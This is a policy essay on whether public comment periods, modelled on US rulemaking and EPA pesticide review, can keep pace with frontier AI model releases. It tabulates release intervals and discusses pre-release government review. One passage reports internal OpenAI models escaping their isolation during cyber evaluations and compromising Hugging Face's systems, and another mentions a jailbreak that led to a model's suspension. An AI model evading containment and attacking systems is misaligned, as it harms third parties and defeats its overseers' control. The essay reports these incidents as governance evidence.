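# Public comment periods and the pace of frontier AI model releases

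## How comment periods work and how often models are released

Public comment lets people check a decision before it becomes final. The deciding body publishes its proposal and the evidence behind it. Anyone may submit objections or further evidence, and the body answers them before it decides. Federal agencies in the United States make many of their regulations this way, and each one usually takes months or longer.

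Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release frontier AI models on a much faster timetable. These are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The company tests a model, judges whether it is safe enough to release, and usually publishes a document defending that judgment around the time of release. Some weeks later it releases another model. In between, it may change the one already in use, sometimes without telling users. If outsiders commented on these safety findings as they do on regulations, the company could easily have replaced the model before anyone answered the comments. How much that matters depends on a few durations, most of which are public.

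### Notice and comment, step by step

American lawyers call the procedure "notice and comment." It is based on section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which is now in the *Government Organization and Employees* title of the United States Code.

The agency starts by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the proposed rule and give either the rule's terms or the subjects and issues involved. Agencies normally put their supporting studies in a public file called the docket, and the comments are added later. Publication opens the comment window, during which anyone may submit "written data, views, or arguments". After the window closes, the agency reviews the comments. The response time is the number of days from the close of the window until the agency publishes a reasoned answer. If the agency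 adopts the rule, it must include a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and courts have interpreted this to mean that it must answer the significant comments, though not every comment. A new rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Section 553 also lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish its reasons with the rule. After the comment period closes, any interested person still has the right under the same section to petition for a rule's amendment or repeal.

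The Act sets no minimum comment period. The familiar 60-day figure comes from executive orders. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (White House, 1993) told agencies to allow "not less than 60 days" in most cases, and President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) repeated the figure as a general norm with exceptions. Later that year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended 60 days for "significant" regulatory actions and at least 30 days for all others, with an explanation whenever an agency allows less (*Rulemaking Comments*, 2011).

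Under Executive Order 12866, a rule is significant if, among other things, it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises novel legal or policy issues. A decision about a frontier model would probably meet that test. None of these texts governs a company's decision to release a product, so they are only a point of comparison for AI, but 60 days is the natural starting figure.

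The Administrative Conference made two other recommendations that would matter for AI. It encouraged agencies, where appropriate, to open a reply period in which people can respond to each other's comments, which lengthens the procedure. It also advised agencies not to treat comments as stale after any fixed time, but to consider issuing a supplemental notice to refresh the record if circumstances have materially changed. Such changes are occasional for most regulations, but in frontier AI they happen every time a developer releases a model.

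Neither the Act nor the Conference's recommendations limit the response time. Significant federal rules also go through review at the White House's budget office, which adds time. Any figure for the response time is therefore an estimate or a choice, while the figures for the comment window come from official texts.

### The documents that people would comment on

AI companies publish several kinds of safety document, and some stay in force much longer than others.

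A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests models, which risk levels it recognises and what it will do at each level. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework applies to successive models, and the developer revises it from time to time.

A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks its models pose and the safeguards it relies on. Anthropic publishes documents under that name. Other companies put much of the same material in a system card, the technical document released with a new model.

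A safety case is a more demanding document. It gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. It has a top-level claim, sub-claims that support it, and tests or analysis behind each. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, but they are still rare in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published templates, and companies have mostly made arguments about one risk at a time, such as sabotage by the model. Safety cases would help commenters, who could say exactly which step of the argument fails. But companies would have to write full safety cases before a comment procedure could be built on them.

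### How often companies release models

The release interval is the time between one company's successive frontier releases. Its measured length depends heavily on which releases one counts.

The table below covers Anthropic and OpenAI releases from August 2025 to November 2026. For Anthropic, it counts every model in the larger Opus and Fable lines and leaves out the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. For OpenAI, it counts the first model released under each new version number. Models that a company launched on the same day count as one release. The release date is the first day anyone outside the company could use the model, even if only selected customers could.

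| Anthropic | Date | Days since previous | OpenAI | Date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
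| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep 2026 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 48 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 49 |

Every Anthropic date except the last comes from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The last is inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists an earliest retirement date exactly one year after each recent launch. The OpenAI dates up to July 2026 come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last two OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a site that records software support periods.

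The median interval between model releases is 45 days for Anthropic and 49 days for OpenAI. Individual intervals vary widely around those medians, including one of 12 days and one of 111 days at Anthropic.

Other counting rules give different figures for the same launches. Including the Sonnet and Haiku models lowers Anthropic's median to 24 days. Counting only the top line, meaning Opus until June 2026 and Fable after that, raises it to 70 days. Neither rule is obviously right. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, so counting only the top line leaves out a model that people might have plenty to say about. The table's rule similarly omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index than the larger Opus 4.1 before it.

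Published counts vary even more. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto points out that much of the fall came from more companies releasing models. The average gap between a single company's releases in 2026 was 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. The Anthropic figure matches the release notes exactly if Sonnet models are included, so it differs from the table only in which models are counted.

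A company has to answer comments only on its own releases, but the outside experts who write comments could face releases from every company, so the 8-day figure better reflects their workload.

Some companies move more slowly. Epoch AI's list shows 166 days between the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, another 93 days before Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and no later Pro model by the start of August. Google released several smaller Flash models in the meantime.

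### Time in the lead and time in service

People who say a model is out of date within weeks may mean that its maker has released a newer one, that another model has become the most capable, or that nobody can use it any longer, and these happen at very different times.

On 2 July 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee published findings on how long AI models stay the most capable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and a model leads from its release until a higher-scoring model is released. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

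The seven-week figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. It also recalculates the index as new results come in, which can change the order. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. A later version of the scores put Fable 5 ahead, which would mean that GPT-5.5 Pro's lead had ended after 47 days.

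The median lead and the median release interval are both about seven weeks, but this is a coincidence. A lead ends when any company releases a better model, while a release interval ends when the same company releases a successor. How long a model leads matters for public comment because new dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable model. Comments that arrive during the lead may concern abilities that no other product has yet.

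Models stay in service far longer. Companies remove most models from their own chat apps fairly early but keep them much longer in the API, the interface through which other firms' software uses them. Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4.1 from the Claude app's menu after 164 days and retired it from the API after exactly a year. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 118 days after release. OpenAI has scheduled its API shutdown for 1 April 2027, 504 days after release.

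Anthropic has retired five of the models it released in 2025, each of which was available in its API for between 360 and 427 days. Some copies remain available after those dates because Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host. Models whose files anyone can download have no retirement date. Access can also be interrupted, as when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026 and restored it 19 days later.

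### A 120-day procedure

Suppose a company opens a 60-day comment window, the standard length in the United States, on the day it releases a model, and then takes another 60 days to publish its answers. The whole process takes 120 days. The response time is an assumption, and answering many comments on a long technical document may take longer.

GPT-5 is a good test case because all the relevant dates are known. OpenAI (2026) announced when it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT, and *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the model's API shutdown date.

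| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and the comment window opens |
| 60 | 6 Oct 2025 | The window closes |
| 61 | 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 loses the lead to GPT-5 Pro |
| 98 | 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 120 | 5 Dec 2025 | OpenAI's answers are due |
| 190 | 13 Feb 2026 | GPT-5 leaves ChatGPT |
| 491 | 11 Dec 2026 | GPT-5 shuts down in the API |

GPT-5 would have lost its lead 59 days before the answers were due, and its successor would have come out 22 days before. But GPT-5 would still have had 70 days left in ChatGPT and more than a year in the API, so if a commenter had found a serious flaw in the safety finding, OpenAI could still have addressed it for many users.

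GPT-5 is a favorable example because its successor came unusually late. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 28 days, which would have been less than halfway through the comment window. The answers would have been due on 13 March 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 were already out and GPT-5.1 had been gone from ChatGPT for two days. GPT-5.1 would still have had 384 days of API service left. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the answers would have come 47 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and about ten months before Opus 4.5's retirement date in January 2027.

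None of the 18 intervals in the table of releases reaches 120 days, so the successor would always have been released before the comments were answered. In 13 cases, it would have been released while people were still writing their comments. A shorter, 30-day window would have closed before the successor's release in 13 cases, but with another 30 days for answers, the process would have finished in time in only five.

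But 120 days is only about a third of the shortest API life among the models that Anthropic released in 2025 and has since retired, and about a quarter of GPT-5.1's. An answer on that schedule comes too late to affect whether the company releases the model, but early enough for the company to change the safeguards on a model that businesses will keep using for most of a year, or to correct a test it plans to reuse on its next model.

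The procedures would also overlap. If a company released a model every 45 to 49 days and each procedure took 120 days, it would usually have two or three running at once. At the pace of early 2026, the seven companies in Segreto's count would together have about 15 open on any given day, and many of the same small group of specialists would be reading all of them.

Proposals for reconciling comment periods with the pace of model releases take one of three approaches. Some shorten the procedure, as a confidential government review of up to 30 days would. Others change when people comment, whether before the release, after it, or at any time while the model is in use. The third approach is to have people comment on something that changes more slowly than the models, most obviously the safety framework.

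## Comment before each model is released

The most direct way to keep comments from becoming outdated is to take them before anyone outside the company can use the model. The company would publish its safety evidence, take public comments, and answer them before deciding whether to release the model. The answers would therefore always come before the release of the model's successor.

Completing the 120-day procedure before each release would delay models by four months. If all companies had to do this, their models would still follow one another every six or seven weeks, but if only one did, competitors would often release better models before its own came out. Anyone who wants comment before release therefore needs to make the procedure much shorter or apply it to fewer models.

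### The case for asking first

A company can retrain a model, strengthen its safeguards or abandon it more easily before release, because other businesses have not yet built products on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate" at which a regulator would decide whether to authorize a high-risk model. If independent tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

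The company also has a reason to answer, because it wants to release the model and must answer the comments first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has proposed licensing the most advanced systems and requiring developers to prove that a system is suitable for release. An objection the company could not answer would then count against it. Without such a rule, the incentive is much weaker, since a company that judges its own answers can meet the deadline with poor ones.

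The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer has published them, it cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. GPT-5 was available in the API long enough for OpenAI to have acted on late comments, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such time after release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

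Public comment might also bring up harms that official testers do not look for or cannot stop. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that pre-release analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. This is weak evidence that the institute missed something, because it has no power to block a release. No one can know whether commenters would have predicted the problem, but a comment period would have given organisations that help victims of image abuse somewhere to raise it.

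### Proposals for review before release

Several recent proposals would require someone outside the company to examine a model before release. They differ on who that should be, and none gives the public a role.

The most detailed proposal, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), comes from Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington. It calls for mandatory vetting of every new frontier model before its launch in the United States. Reviewers would decide only whether the model is safe to release, and the company could not release a model that failed. Any decision to block or release would be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else.

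Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already evaluates models when companies volunteer them. Sexton wants to raise its budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. The other is a new kind of private auditor, which the government would license and the AI companies would pay. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, include such auditors, but Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it is released.

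Sexton asks that evaluations be "as transparent as practicable" so that the public can understand how reviewers reached their decision. That would give people an explanation, but no chance to object before the decision was made. Sexton is also wary of slow procedure, pointing out that companies release frontier models within months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

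In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its findings on 18 November 2026. The ten gaps it identified include irreversible release, the absence of safety evidence before release, the lack of independent verification of companies' claims, and the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment. The committee makes recommendations on each. The AI Security Institute currently needs companies' consent to test their models. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models this way, some before release and some after, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

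The ten gaps do not include a lack of public comment on individual models. The committee wants the Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It did invite evidence from the public when it published its findings, but on a policy question, Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports some of this, calling for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before deployment. The US government already reviews some models confidentially under Executive Order 14409, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that officials had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

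Public comment before release would therefore be an addition to all these schemes. It would also depend on them, because commenters have little leverage unless someone other than the company can delay the release.

### How pesticide regulators take comment on new products

US pesticide regulation has a gatekeeper that takes public comment on individual products. A company cannot sell a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the chemical that kills or repels the pest, until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. When an application arrives, the agency publishes a notice with the applicant's name, the ingredient, the proposed uses and the target pests. The notice opens a docket and a 30-day comment window, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration*.

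Agency scientists then evaluate the applicant's studies and assess the risks. Once they have drafted a decision, EPA adds the documents to the docket and takes comments a second time. The law requires only the first comment period, and EPA offers the second as part of a process it announced in 2009. For biopesticides, which come from natural sources such as bacteria and plants, the second period normally lasts 15 days. In May 2025, EPA (2025) invited comment this way on its proposed decision to register isocycloseram, a new insecticide.

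The full review takes far longer than the comment windows. EPA's *PRIA Fee Category Table* allows 36 months for a new pesticide ingredient used on food, or 27 months if it qualifies as reduced-risk. The 36-month review costs the applicant about $1.1 million. Congress set the 36-month period in a fee schedule in the U.S. Code (2022). If the two comment windows last 30 days each, they take up less than 6 percent of that time. Pesticide approval takes years mostly because of the scientific evaluation, so AI regulators could adopt similar comment windows without making developers wait years.

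They could also borrow the EPA's way of choosing cases. The agency runs this process only for new active ingredients, for the first use of an ingredient on food, outdoors or in homes, and for other actions of significant interest. The isocycloseram proposal covered ten products at once. The AI equivalent would be a single comment period for a group of models with similar abilities, and another only when a model could do something new and dangerous.

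The comparison is weaker in two respects. An active ingredient does not change during the review, while an AI company may keep adjusting its model until the day of release. Pesticide commenters also read risk assessments by the agency's own scientists, whereas people commenting on an AI model would mostly be reading the company's own account, unless an official reviewer published one too.

### Ways to shorten the wait

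A company could publish a draft of its safety case while it is still testing the model, with the results so far and a list of the tests still to come. Commenters could then criticize a test before the company had finished running it. If they thought a set of hacking exercises was too easy, for instance, the company could add harder ones with little extra work. Some comments might address results that later changed, so the company would have to post new results as they came in. Full safety cases are still rare, so many companies would have to begin with a draft risk report or system card.

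The comment period could also run at the same time as official review, as the EPA's first window does. If officials need 30 days with a model anyway, a comment procedure that finishes within those 30 days adds no delay. Officials could also follow up the better comments. For example, if a commenter suspects that a safeguard fails in Portuguese, a government tester could check this on the unreleased model, which the commenter cannot do.

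Requiring comment only when a model crosses a new capability threshold would save the most time. Belfield explains that regulators have tended to use computing power as the trigger instead because people often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained or even released it, whereas the company knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. When Belfield wrote, the standard threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The difficulty of predicting capabilities matters less for comment before release than for approval before training, because by then the company has a finished model to test.

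If a company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, it can avoid comment by finding that the model falls just short. In September 2026, the UK committee asked four AI companies whether they should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies and national laboratories set the levels. Within six months, they would publish a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the safeguards that each level requires. The first model from each company to reach a new level could then trigger comment. The Future of Life Institute would use several thresholds, any one of which would trigger scrutiny, so staying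 below the computation threshold would not be enough to avoid it.

How much work this would save depends on where the thresholds are. As a rough guide, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed about once every 50 days, far less often than the industry releases flagship models. At the pace of early 2026, requiring comment only on a new overall leader would have cut the number of procedures by more than four-fifths. But overall ability is a poor measure of danger, because a model that is average at most tasks might be the first to help a novice make a pathogen. Thresholds based on hazard levels would cover that model, and models might still cross them less often than the lead changes, but nobody can tell until the levels are defined.

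### A 30-day schedule

A one-month schedule can combine the first two ways of saving time. In the illustrative schedule below, the comment window lasts 15 days, the same as the EPA's normal window for biopesticides, and officials review the model throughout.

| Day | What the company does | What commenters and officials do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publishes the draft safety case and a list of unfinished tests | Comment window opens; officials get access to the model |
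| 1–4 | Answers factual questions in the docket | Commenters read the draft and ask for missing details |
| 5–7 | Posts the remaining test results | Officials begin their own tests |
| 8–15 | Starts work on problems that early comments have raised | Commenters send their main objections; the window closes on day 15 |
| 16–18 | Picks out the comments that could change the decision | Officials add their own concerns |
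| 19–25 | Repeats tests and changes safeguards | Officials check the changes |
| 26–28 | Drafts its answers | Officials finish their review |
| 29 | Publishes the answers and the final safety case | Commenters can see what changed |
| 30 | Releases the model or announces a delay | |

A 30-day comment period might delay a release by less than 30 days. If the company would have spent the first week finishing its tests anyway, the added delay is about three weeks, and less if official review would have held up the release regardless.

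Commenters see the remaining results on day 7 and have to finish by day 15, so they have eight days to review a document that may run to hundreds of pages. The whole schedule is half as long as the usual comment window for a significant federal regulation.

The second half of the month is also tight. A company can rerun an automated test between day 19 and day 25, but it probably cannot recruit volunteers for a new experiment on whether the model helps novices. If a serious comment called for such an experiment, the company would have to postpone the release or go ahead without answering the question. The rules would need to specify in advance who decides. At a minimum, the company should have to list the unresolved objections and explain why it is releasing the model anyway.

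Even at this speed, procedures would overlap. To release GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, OpenAI would have had to open comment on 11 November, two days before it released GPT-5.1. Commenters would have been assessing the newer model before they had used the older one. The same thing would have happened in five of the 18 intervals in the table of releases. At Anthropic, the procedures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 would have overlapped for 18 days in May 2026. A capability threshold would remove some of these overlaps, depending on which models crossed it.

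### A changing model that outsiders cannot use

Companies keep working on a model until shortly before release, so the draft might describe a version that no longer exists by the time comments arrive. A rule could address this by letting the company strengthen safeguards but not add capabilities during the comment window, and by requiring it to log every change in the docket. If the company wanted to make the model more capable after day 0, it would have to restart the comment period, which would encourage it to wait until the model was nearly finished before opening comment. This rule would be better than freezing the model completely on day 0, which would be simpler but would prevent the company from fixing flaws that commenters found.

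A harder problem is that outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use. They can still check the company's reasoning from documents, which is largely how pesticide commenters work too. A reader may notice that a company tested a model's hacking skills without the tools that real attackers use, or that it inferred good behavior over a week from tests lasting an hour. But some flaws appear only when people try to break the product. Claude Fable 5, for example, was suspended three days after its launch. Sexton recounts that the US government ordered the suspension after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Commenters probably could not have found that flaw by reading a safety case.

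Limited early access would help. Under Sexton's tiered release, defenders of critical infrastructure would use the model before the general public and could put their findings in the docket. Belfield envisages similar "structured access" for independent testers. Most commenters would still depend on what these testers chose to publish, and the testers might have to withhold details of working attacks. The public could judge whether the testing was broad enough, but would have to take some of the results on trust.

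### Use inside the company before release

A longer comment window or better access would not help if the danger begins before the window opens. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and found that governance of this use appeared absent. Toh (October 2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

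On 16 July of that year, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. By OpenAI's account, it was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Comment before release would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the kind of testing that a company does to write its safety case.

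A company's internal models also affect the models it builds next. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces that part. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. A model can therefore shape its successors before outsiders know that it exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry that some models may be too dangerous ever to release. If only a release triggered a comment period, nobody would comment on those models, even though the company might go on using them.

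Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Using a chart by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Brinton estimates that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Under this rule, comment before release would also come before most internal use. But a company could not use its best model for research during the procedure, so it would press even harder to shorten the procedure. The rule would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since companies would still have to test models before releasing them.

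The other response is to start comment earlier. Belfield suggests that before a large training run, companies might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and that outside assessors could give feedback on it. Time is less of a problem at that stage, because companies plan such runs well ahead and the largest take months, but there is less evidence, because the company can only predict what the model will be able to do. Comment could instead open when most employees get access to a model. METR's chart dates Anthropic's internal models this way, so a company can identify that date.

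Public comment on internal models would be difficult even with a clear starting date. A company can change these models continuously without giving them version numbers, and a public draft would show competitors and attackers abilities that the company had kept secret. The FRONTIER Act, as Sexton describes the bill, would instead require an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Officials could act on such a report within days and without publishing it.

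## A short confidential review instead of public comment

Some people who want outside scrutiny before release think there is no time for public comment. They would instead have government testers, and perhaps a few chosen experts, examine the model in private for a few weeks before release. These reviewers could use the model, which most public commenters could not, and officials could draw on classified knowledge of how attackers work. The company would not have to show competitors what its unreleased model can do. The United States has used a version of this approach since June 2026.

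### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign a frontier AI order on 21 May 2026. The draft reportedly asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release, while AI companies reportedly wanted 14 days. Trump put off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. According to a law firm's commentary, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump was reportedly worried about competition from Chinese models. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

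The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), outlines the review. Agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and together they choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

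In the order, the 30 days come before the date the developer plans to give the model to those trusted partners, though many news reports described them as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long only partners can have the model, so the public could wait much longer even if everyone keeps to the 30-day limit.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Officials might still test for other dangers once they had access to a covered model, but the order does not require them to.

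Participation is voluntary, with no penalty for declining, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that companies that decline might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

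### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so officials dealt with the first two important models without one.

Claude Fable 5's suspension in June began when Amazon reported a jailbreak. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

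This was an export control on a product already in use, so it shows little about how a review before release would work, but it does show what can happen without a standard agreed beforehand. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the company and the government had no shared view of how serious a jailbreak must be to raise an alarm. One source told Axios that an agreed scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

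GPT-5.6's release came closer to the procedure in the order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Everyone else got the model on 9 July, 13 days later. The table of releases uses the July date, but counting from the preview would leave OpenAI's median interval at 49 days. Officials had seen the model's capabilities before 26 June, but OpenAI did not give the date, so the full length of the review is unknown.

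OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to release the model widely within weeks and develop a repeatable process for later models. After the restrictions ended, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" and expected to improve it next time. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting, for the country and for the developers.

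People also disagreed about whether the review was voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had set up involuntary preapproval in practice, citing Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. A White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide the timing and scope of a release.

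The official was right about the order, but OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had, in effect, taken a competitor's best model off the market. A company in that position could refuse, but would have to expect the same might happen to its own product.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. The government did not publish the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*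 (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

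On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on the government's letter and its index of the documents. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page Word file dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. In early November, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

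The first message about partners in the index is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, and the last is from 17 September. The government was therefore clearing partners five weeks before it had a finished framework, and it continued afterwards. According to the index, officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to them. This suggests that AI companies put forward their own customers and the government chose among them.

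The official reason for secrecy has changed. In August, a White House official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework.

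The three companies that saw the draft reportedly asked the government not to interfere with their A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework also reportedly applies only to proprietary models. If so, it leaves out open-weight models, for which the case for review before release is strongest.

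### What 14, 30 and 90 days would cost

The main argument for keeping review short is that a frontier model loses much of its value during review. Two durations help to test this. The median time in the lead is about seven weeks, and open-weight models take about three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones, according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. That lag varies, so the percentages based on it are approximate.

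| Length of review | Share of the median lead | Share of the open-weight gap | Cases, out of 18, in which the next model's review would start before this model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 15% | 1 |
| 30 days | 61% | 33% | 5 |
| 90 days | 184% | 99% | 16 |

The last column uses the intervals in the table of releases and assumes that every model goes through a full-length review.

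Given these figures, the companies' objection to 90 days seems reasonable. If one company had to wait that long and its competitors did not, its typical model would already be behind on the day it came out. Even OpenAI's o1, which led for 98 days, would have led for only eight. A 90-day wait would also use up nearly all of the lead over open-weight models, or about 60 percent of it if that lead has grown to five months.

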